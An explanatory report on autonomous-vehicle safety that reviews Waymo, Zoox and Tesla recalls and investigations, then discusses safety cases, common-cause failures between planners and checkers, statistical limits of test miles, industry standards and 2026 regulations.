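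In December 2025, Zoox recalled 332 vehicles, including test vehicles with human drivers. The company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* that its vehicles sometimes crossed the lane line "unnecessarily" at or near junctions. This is the kind of fault that a map check catches most directly, since software that compares the car's outline with the mapped lane would detect each crossing. Such a check needs exceptions, though, because some crossings are necessary, as Elluswamy's puddle example showed.

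### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or began to stop for such buses, then drove on while the signals were still active. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This caused no known problems until a release on 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove past the stop arm to clear the way.

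The fault therefore began in the forecasts of other road users and led the car itself to move illegally. The feature that produced this movement had not changed, but its input had. Raquel Urtasun of Waabi had complained that a small change in one module forces engineers to retune the later ones, and this is an example.

A hard constraint against passing a stopped school bus while its lights flash or its arm is out could have prevented these violations. The car had usually detected the signals, since it had slowed or stopped for them. Waymo made a similar change, so its software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying still for the bus. The company says its cars also have a validation layer that checks trajectories against traffic law, but its report doesn't explain why that layer didn't reject these trajectories.

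NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). Waymo says its engineers also identified the behaviour in October. It updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The school bus violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes, reports that it is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026 and similar ones. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which tests whether a remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

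The finding that most incidents came after the update is less damning than it sounds, because the periods before and after it differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and nearly a year passed between the update's completion and the query. Even with a summer holiday in that year, most violations would fall after the update if the rate stayed constant or dropped somewhat. A proper comparison needs the number of incidents and the number of encounters with school buses in each period. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA treats the incident total as confidential. It also notes that the Austin school district documented 19 violations while NHTSA's summary lists eight Austin citations, and finds no explanation for the difference. Waymo says it has had no citations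 since March 2026.

The later incidents show that Waymo's explanation was incomplete or that its remedy did not always work. NHTSA has not yet determined the cause. If the cars failed to detect the signals, a written rule about stop arms would not have helped.

A separate investigation concerns a collision near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and a Waymo hit the child, causing minor injuries. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby because it was drop-off time. Investigators have not identified a failed component. Mobileye's rule about limited visibility is the relevant safeguard for a child hidden behind a vehicle, since it would keep the car slow enough to stop in time.

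### Closed lanes and police directions

Roadworks change which lanes are legal, often overnight. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways. On 18 May, seven more entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones. Waymo lists these 13 cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed on 2 July to recall 3,871 vehicles.

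Waymo attributes the entries to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These faults need different remedies, because a hard constraint against entering could have stopped a car that recognised the zone but not one that didn't. The report doesn't give the number of cars that recognised the zone.

A collision check and a map check can both miss a lane closure marked by cones. If the cones are 15 metres apart, a car 5 metres long can steer between them without touching one, so its path passes the collision check. The path also passes the map check if the stored map still shows the lane as open. The software has to interpret the row of cones as a line and treat everything behind it as closed.

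A map can help with planned closures. The Phoenix zones were scheduled, so an up-to-date list of closures could have kept the cars off those ramps. Waymo's remedy includes such operational changes, better recognition of construction zones, lower speed when the car may be in one, and more help from remote staff. The company resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

The cars then entered closed lanes again. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In another incident, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing all the traffic behind them, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

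On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city, although the order covers only California.

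Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes and had no permanent remedy yet. The other concerns people directing traffic, and Waymo had finished the software update for it on 6 November. That recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

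Rivers, citing the recall documents, gives 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. The Machine Record mentions a news report that gives 3,871, the same figure as in the July filing, so the report probably repeated the older number.

Rivers describes the fault with police directions as a failure to stay stopped. If so, the car may have dropped the officer's instruction when it lost sight of the officer. Cruise's software made a different mistake with a hidden object: it kept using an outdated estimate of the front of the bus. A written rule could require the car to follow the officer's last instruction until the officer or someone else releases it. The car would still need a learned component to read the gesture, and it might wait a long time if the officer had left.

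### Red lights and Tesla's Full Self-Driving

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.9 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving, after reports that cars using the system had broken ordinary traffic rules by running red lights or driving into oncoming lanes. The system requires a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary, so each violation also involves a driver who did not intervene in time.

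A preliminary evaluation does not establish a defect, and the reports of violations do not show why the cars proceeded. A written red-light rule would have prevented only the violations in which the software had identified the correct signal and its color.

The Tesla investigation can't be compared directly with Waymo's school-bus cases. Waymo's cars have no driver to correct them, and the company owns every vehicle and its recordings. Many reports about Tesla come from owners, who may not report violations they corrected or didn't notice.

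### Waymo's crash record per mile

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The company calculates that they have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, Rivers notes. Waymo divides its cars' crashes by the miles they have driven and compares the result with an estimated human rate for comparable driving. The human rate comes mainly from police records, which miss many minor crashes, so analysts have to adjust for them. The adjustment matters less for serious crashes, which the police nearly always record.

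Serious crashes are rare, so any single percentage given for the improvement is uncertain. If human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had two, the reduction would be 95 per cent. But with only two crashes, the robotaxis' true average over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.2. The real reduction could therefore be between 82 and 99 per cent, which is large even at the low end.

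The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the comparison does not show how the cars would do against a careful, sober driver. The rate also depends on where the cars drive. A record built mostly on city streets is weak evidence of how the cars perform on freeways, which Waymo opened to passengers later and has now left.

Crash rates also leave out most of the failures in the recall reports. The 12 school-bus citations, the 13 entries into construction zones and the 11 later closed-lane incidents involved no collisions, but they endangered children and road workers. Waymo compared its school-bus violations with human behaviour before deciding on the recall, but left the figures out of its report.

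A fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still be unsafe in one kind of place. An average over all miles also doesn't show how much the learned driver contributes compared with the maps, rules and checks around it.

### The cases compared

The middle column gives what the company or regulator has stated. The last column is inference.

| Case | Failed element | Could a map or traffic rule have caught it? |
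|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | Forecast: the software assumed that a hidden front section kept moving | Not a lane rule; probably a following-distance rule |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Forecast of the pickup's motion | Not a lane rule; possibly a distance check on its measured position |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Avoidance of poles; Waymo updated software and map | Probably, if the map kept cars away from the pole |
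| Waymo, gates and chains, 2025 recall | Avoidance of certain barriers | Only if the map recorded the barrier as closed |
| Zoox, car leaving a driveway, 2025 | Overconfident forecast that the car would continue | A right-of-way rule might have helped, but would harm forecasts of drivers who pull out |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 recall | A changed prediction method led cars to clear the way for buses | Yes, a rule on the car's own path, if it detected the bus signals |
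| Waymo, school buses after the update | Not yet established | Depends on whether the cars detected the signals |
| Zoox, lane lines, December 2025 | The car's own path; cause not stated | Yes, a lane check with exceptions for obstructions |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica, 2026 | None established | Possibly a rule on speed where the view is blocked |
| Waymo, flooded lanes, 2026 | The car slowed after detecting water but did not stop | A stopping rule could have; a map helps only with known flood spots |
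| Waymo, construction zones, April–May 2026 | Recognition of the zone, or its priority against other hazards | A closure list for planned works; a rule only where the car recognised the zone |
| Waymo, closed lanes, October–November 2026 | Cause not stated; remedy in development | Possibly, with current closure data or correct reading of cones |
| Waymo, police directions, 2026 | Response after the officer was hidden | Possibly a rule to hold the last instruction; no map could |
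| Tesla, Full Self-Driving | None established when the investigation opened | A red-light rule could, if the car read the right signal correctly |

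## Arguing that the whole vehicle is safe

A car can be unsafe even if its red-light rule works exactly as written, so developers also need a safety case, which argues that the whole vehicle is safe. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In practice, "safe enough" usually means the absence of unreasonable risk. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), the EU's rules for driverless vehicles and UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane-keeping, both use that definition and take human driving as the baseline.

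### How a forecaster fits into the argument

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each one. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main goal at the top and test results or proofs at the bottom. The tree helps reviewers spot unsupported claims, but as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* points out, it offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough.

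Learned and non-learned components need different evidence. Nobody can prove that a forecaster's predictions will always include the path a driver is about to take. Engineers can only measure how often it misses that path on recordings it wasn't trained on, and break the results down by junctions, night driving, cyclists and so on. For a written rule, they can prove or thoroughly test that the code matches the formula, but they still need to measure how often the rule's inputs are wrong.

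A sensible safety case therefore rests on showing that the run-time checker and the fallback manoeuvre keep the car from causing a collision even when the forecast is wrong, provided that other road users stay within stated limits. A good forecaster makes the ride smoother and the fallback less frequent. If drivers can exceed the stated limits, the case must also include an estimate of how often they do.

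If a wrapper corrects the forecasts, the safety argument should also show that it doesn't remove futures the planner should prepare for. A low off-road rate is not evidence of this. Better evidence would come from replaying scenes in which drivers broke a rule, counting how often the wrapper deleted the path the driver actually took, and comparing how the planner behaves with and without the wrapper.

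### Taking one claim apart

The claim "the car does not cross a red light", for example, is too strong, because a police officer may wave the car through and some turns on red are legal. A more accurate version is that the car's front bumper does not cross the stop line while the signal for its lane and turn is red, unless the law or a person directing traffic permits it. This version depends on at least five other claims.

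| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the car reads the signal's colour early enough to stop | Error rates per approach to a junction, split by distance, glare, rain and blocked views | A lorry hides the signal, or a lamp has failed |
| Map association: the software uses the signal that governs the car's lane and turn | Surveys of sampled junctions, and the time taken to correct the map after a change | Roadworks bring temporary signals, or the map links a turn arrow to the wrong lane |
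| Forecast: the software predicts whether the signal will turn red before the car reaches the line, and what nearby vehicles will do | Measured yellow times, and planner tests with deliberately wrong forecasts | The yellow is shorter than expected, or the car ahead stops and leaves no room beyond the line |
| Plan: the planner stops the car before the line | Simulation, track tests and violation records from public roads | Another aim, such as clearing the way for a bus, outweighs the rule |
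| Checker: it rejects every trajectory that crosses on red, while the fallback can still stop the car | Proofs or tests of the code, deliberately bad plans, and braking tests on wet roads | It rejects the trajectory too late, or relies on the same wrong colour as the planner |

The claim also depends on the car's estimate of its own position and on its brakes.

The forecast matters most when the light is yellow. Suppose a car approaches at 15 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It needs 45 metres to stop. If the yellow lasts four seconds, the car can cover 60 metres before the red without slowing, so from any distance it can either stop or reach the line in time. On a wet road, where the car plans to brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 64 metres to stop. If it is 62 metres from the line when the yellow begins, it can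 neither stop at that rate nor reach the line before the red. The planner has to approach more slowly or brake harder, and the evidence for the claim has to cover yellow times and wet roads.

Rough numbers show which sub-claims matter most. For one approach to a red signal, let $e_s$ be the probability that the car reads the colour as green, $e_m$ the probability that it uses the wrong signal, $p$ the probability that the planner would cross even with correct inputs, and $c$ the probability that the checker misses such a plan. Leaving out the yellow phase and mechanical faults,

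$$P(\text{crosses on red})\le e_s+e_m+p\,c .$$

Suppose that $e_s$ is 2 in a million, $e_m$ is 1 in a million, $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $c$ is 1 in 1,000. The total is 3.1 in a million, and 3.0 of that comes from wrong inputs, so even a perfect checker would lower it by only 0.1 in a million. A second source for the signal colour would help far more. For example, the car could compare its reading with the movement of cross traffic, as Yan and colleagues did to correct signal labels in recordings.

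### When the planner and the checker fail together

The safety case for adding a simple checker to a complex planner often relies on multiplying the planner's failure rate by the fraction of failures the checker misses. Suppose the planner fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and the checker misses one such failure in 1,000. If the checker's misses are independent of the planner's failures, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in 100 million hours.

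Now suppose that 5 per cent of the planner's failures have a cause that also blinds the checker, such as a wrong map. Let $\lambda$ be the planner's failure rate, $\beta$ the share of failures with a shared cause and $m$ the share of the remaining failures that the checker misses. The combined rate is

$$r=\lambda\,[\beta+(1-\beta)\,m]=10^{-5}\times(0.05+0.95\times0.001)\approx5.1\times10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}.$$

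That is about once in 2 million hours, roughly 50 times worse. The table shows the average time between dangerous trajectories that get through, first with this checker and then with one that is a thousand times better at catching independent failures.

| Share of planner failures that also blind the checker | Checker misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Checker misses 1 in 1,000,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
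| None | 100 million hours | 100 billion hours |
| 0.1% | 50 million hours | 100 million hours |
| 1% | 9 million hours | 10 million hours |
| 5% | 2 million hours | 2 million hours |

When 5 per cent of failures have a shared cause, the better checker barely lowers the rate, but halving that share to 2.5 per cent would nearly halve it. Engineers therefore gain more from giving the checker its own sensors or map source than from refining its formula.

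Vyas and Xu (2024), in *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles*, recommend using different sensors and algorithms for the same task to reduce common-cause failures. They also warn that each added component makes the system more complex and costly.

The calculation also assumes that the fallback always works. If the fallback fails to prevent harm in one of every 200 justified rejections, that alone adds a failure every 20 million hours, five times the rate originally calculated for both components together.

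### Needless braking and blocked roads

The safety case needs to limit how often the checker rejects safe trajectories as well as how often it accepts dangerous ones, because a checker that rejected every trajectory would prevent the car from moving at all.

False alarms can also injure people. Suppose a checker brakes hard unnecessarily once every 100 hours, and one in 100,000 of these stops injures someone in a rear-end collision. A stricter setting reduces the share of planner failures the checker misses from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, but increases unnecessary braking to once every 10 hours. With the planner from the earlier example, and if planner and checker failures share no causes, the stricter setting prevents one dangerous trajectory in about 110 million hours and adds one rear-end injury in about 1.1 million hours. It is worthwhile only if a dangerous trajectory is more than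 100 times as harmful as a rear-end injury.

If the fallback ends in a full stop, the car may need help to start again. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers the manoeuvre that a driverless vehicle makes after a serious fault or when it leaves its operational design domain. The car must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may drive off only after its self-checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause is gone.

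In a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day, one false stop of this kind per 1,000 driving hours would strand 30 cars a day. If each blocked a lane for 10 minutes, the fleet would block lanes for five hours a day in total. A power cut that darkens the signals in one district could also make every car there stop and ask for remote help at once, so having enough remote-help staff for an average day would not be sufficient.

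Vyas and Xu likewise note that robotaxis forced to stop after a major failure can disrupt traffic. They favour "fail-operational" designs, in which a car keeps driving with reduced abilities after a fault. A car that has lost one sensor might continue slowly to the next lay-by. Such designs require a second system good enough to drive, which is much harder to build than one that only brakes.

Regulators have begun to treat obstruction as a fault too. The new UN rules on automated driving include a paragraph on unreasonable disruption to traffic. Under a revision that Britain proposed in April 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026), cars could still slow for lights, use on-ramps and wait at unprotected turns, even though this makes other drivers adjust. Stopping in an empty lane because of a false alarm would be harder to justify.

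### What test miles can show

Test driving without any accidents gives only an upper limit on the accident rate. If a type of event happens at a constant rate $r$ per mile, the probability of seeing none in $N$ miles is about $e^{-rN}$. Setting that to 5 per cent gives

$$r=\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

If no events occur in $N$ miles, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below $3/N$. One event raises the limit to about $4.7/N$.

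The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet drove 200 million miles, Waymo's total by mid-2026, without a death, we could conclude only that its death rate was below 1.5 per 100 million miles. That would not show that it was safer than the average driver on this measure. Injuries and serious crashes are more common, so the same mileage allows a much clearer comparison on those measures.

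Test driving cannot practically confirm the multiplied figure of one failure in 100 million hours. Confirming it would take 300 million hours without a failure, or 7.5 billion miles at 25 miles per hour. A fleet driving two million miles a week would need about 72 years. The figure therefore has to come from the argument about components, which is why the assumption that they fail independently is so important.

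Directly measuring the share of planner failures that the checker misses is just as hard. To show that this share is below 0.1 per cent, engineers need to observe 3,000 planner failures, all caught by the checker. At one planner failure in 100,000 hours, that again takes 300 million hours. Engineers can instead introduce faults deliberately, for example by moving a signal to the wrong lane in a test map, and check whether the planner and the checker both go wrong. This is much faster, but it covers only the faults that somebody thought of.

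Miles are also the wrong unit for rare situations. A car may drive a million miles and meet only 300 stopped school buses. Even if it obeyed the law each time, the upper bound on its violation rate would be one in 100 encounters, which is far too high to be reassuring. Simulation can supply more encounters. A million simulated buses without a violation would lower that bound to 3 in a million, but only for buses as the simulator represents them.

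A system can be unsafe even when each component scores well, partly because the same scenes are hard for different components. Suppose two signal detectors each misread one signal in 1,000. If the errors are independent and equally likely on every approach, both detectors are wrong once in a million approaches. Now suppose all the errors occur in the 1 per cent of approaches with low sun, where each detector is wrong one time in 10. If the errors are independent within those approaches, both detectors are wrong in one of every 100 of them, or one in 10,000 approaches overall. The pair then fails 100 times as often, although each detector's score is unchanged.

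Components can also adapt to one another's errors, which may explain why the planner DTPP scored lower with perfect forecasts than with its own.

### What to test again after an update

Evidence from an old software version applies to a new one only if the two behave alike in the respects that matter. If a company releases new software every four weeks and drives two million miles a week, each version covers 8 million miles. If no events of a given kind occur in those miles, they support only an upper limit of one event per 2.7 million miles. To claim a lower rate, the company has to argue that earlier miles still count, and the strength of that argument depends on what changed between versions.

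| Change | What it can upset | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New forecaster or other trained model | Errors move to new scenes, and planners or wrappers tuned to the old errors may do worse | The whole car in simulation and on the road, the checker's rejection rate, and failures shared with the checker |
| New map | Lane links, signal assignments and drivable areas change, and some cars may still have the old map | Every rule that uses the changed features, on routes through the changed area, and a sample elsewhere in case the map-making software changed |
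| New or edited rule | It may conflict with other rules, cause more false alarms or leave the planner with no allowed path | Scenes in which the rule applies, exceptions such as police directions, and the fallback |

A new forecaster is the hardest case because retraining can change its output in any scene. Engineers can find these changes much faster by running the old and new versions on the same recorded and simulated scenes than by driving on the road. If the new version passes 30 scenes that the old one failed but fails 12 that the old one passed, the overall pass rate has improved, but engineers still have to examine the 12 new failures. The tests also need to include the rest of the car, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed.

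Even a small rule change can require retraining the planner. If engineers used the old rule to generate training examples or calculate rewards, the planner may keep proposing actions that the new rule forbids, and the checker would repeatedly reject them.

### Waymo's readiness criteria

Waymo has published more about its own decisions than most developers. Waymo (2023) set out an approach to safety cases that considers hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether its system is ready for deployment.

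Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria for testing whether the system meets its stated requirements, performs well for the planned service and location, reduces known risks and has monitoring to catch new ones. Waymo uses several criteria because it thinks no single measure can establish safety. It applies the same review to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle types. A steering committee and a Safety Board oversee the decision to deploy. The post gives no numerical limits.

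Waymo's older papers give more detail about some of the evidence. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo evaluates its driving software on avoiding crashes, completing trips without a driver and obeying driving rules. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes testing each candidate release in a set of simulated scenarios for its planned area. Waymo combines the results for collisions and serious injuries and compares them with limits set in advance. It separately records which scenarios carry over from earlier releases and which are new.

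The 2020 paper also explains why Waymo does not base its safety argument on formal distance models like Mobileye's. The industry would first have to agree on the models' input values for a wide range of traffic. Some of these models also focus on keeping the car from being at fault, and do not fully cover what it should do when others behave unreasonably.

The main weakness of the criteria is that Waymo applies them to itself. In August 2025, three months after publishing them, Waymo released the software that drove past stopped school buses. If that release went through this review, the review missed the fault. Favaro (2026) ends the journal version, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, with a statement of limitations for companies that want to copy the criteria, and says the criteria depend on suitable safety management within the company.

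### What the standards cover

Industry standards divide the problem by type of failure, and ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics and software. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) summarises its method as analysing the hazards, setting safety goals, rating each goal, and tracing every requirement to a test. The ratings run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. For random hardware faults at ASIL D, the standard's target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, the same figure as in the multiplied example. The target does not cover a neural network's mistakes.

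ISO 26262 also lets engineers divide a strict requirement between two components, so that a checker can meet ASIL D while the complex planner meets a lower level. The engineers have to show that the components are sufficiently independent, which includes looking for causes that could make both fail. This requirement is the closest the standards come to the shared-cause calculation.

ISO 21448 covers failures that ISO 26262 does not, such as a forecaster that runs without a fault but predicts the wrong path. It also covers foreseeable misuse. Under this standard, engineers look for conditions that expose the system's limits, such as low sun on a signal, and reduce the risk from them. It also applies to rule-based components, because a red-light check can fail due to a wrong map even when its code has no fault.

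ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including training data and the safety argument for a trained component. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design and testing of a whole automated driving system. UL 4600, from Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case Research, is a standard for the safety case. Waymo's 2020 paper describes it as setting goals that the safety case must meet without prescribing a design process or a technology.

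A company can follow all of these and still have a weak safety argument. None of them sets a maximum miss rate for a forecaster or determines how much evidence of independence is enough for a particular car. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that collecting the documents that standards require was once an acceptable way to argue that driver assistance is safe, but is no longer enough for automated driving.

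### Regulations in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle-standards forum in Geneva approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, monitor their cars in service and show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also show, through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, that it follows traffic rules.

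The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, but those in the 1998 agreement, which include the United States, Canada and China, do not, CTV News reports. Countries in the 1958 agreement have six months from 30 July to object to the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, according to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News expected the rules to take effect sooner, within about a month.

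Under the rules, approval depends mainly on the quality of the manufacturer's safety argument. According to session notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Approval authorities will therefore have to judge, for example, whether a planner and its checker are independent.

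The UN rules do not appear to require a separate checker. Siddartha Khastgir calls them technology-neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). In *Shaping the standard* (2026), CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, welcomes the fact that they do not tie companies to one technical solution.

Since 2022, EU rules have required the car to obey the traffic rules of the country where it drives, and the approval authority checks this on real roads. The rules give redundancy with a separate system as only one of several example designs. A manufacturer that chooses a back-up must explain how control passes to it, what checks it contains and what its limits are. The authority also simulates faults in individual units, which would test the checker's response to a failed computer but not necessarily to a wrong map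 that several units share.

The EU also requires manufacturers to show that the system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant type of scenario, so a low overall crash rate would not make up for poor driving in construction zones. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* similarly criticises decisions based on net risk alone and adds legal and ethical considerations.

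Most driverless vehicle types in the EU are still limited to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible only for automated valet parking, at up to 30 kilometres per hour. Its tests include giving way when leaving a parking space and at junctions.

| Jurisdiction | Position | Compliance with traffic rules | Separate checker |
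|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 1958 agreement | Due to take effect at the end of January 2027 | Manufacturer must demonstrate it | Apparently not required |
| EU | Rules in force, with a cap on numbers except for valet parking | Required | Optional |
| UK | Automated Vehicles Act passed in 2024 | Risk of breaking traffic law must be acceptably low | Not specified in the Act |
| United States | Voted for the global rules, which need domestic adoption to bind companies | Mostly a matter of state law | Apparently not required by the global rules |
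| China | National standard drafted and awaiting approval in June 2026 | Builds on the global rules, with more detail | Not mentioned in published summaries |

The British wording is more realistic for a learned driver than an absolute duty never to break traffic rules, because a company can measure a violation rate but can't prove that it is zero. The Act also calls for safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

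In January 2026, NHTSA asked for views on the draft global rules and how they might relate to future American action in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start adopting a rule after the vote, but they may decline if they explain why. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's mandatory standard will set more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Both drive themselves in defined conditions, but only Level 3 systems need a person on call. The standard also includes standardised test scenarios, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026).

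The UN rules do not specify how large a software change must be before a manufacturer has to renew its evidence. A drafting-group document from May 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, lists "system updates and thresholds" and safety-case requirements among topics for further work. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and says they should not count as definitive validation of the technology.
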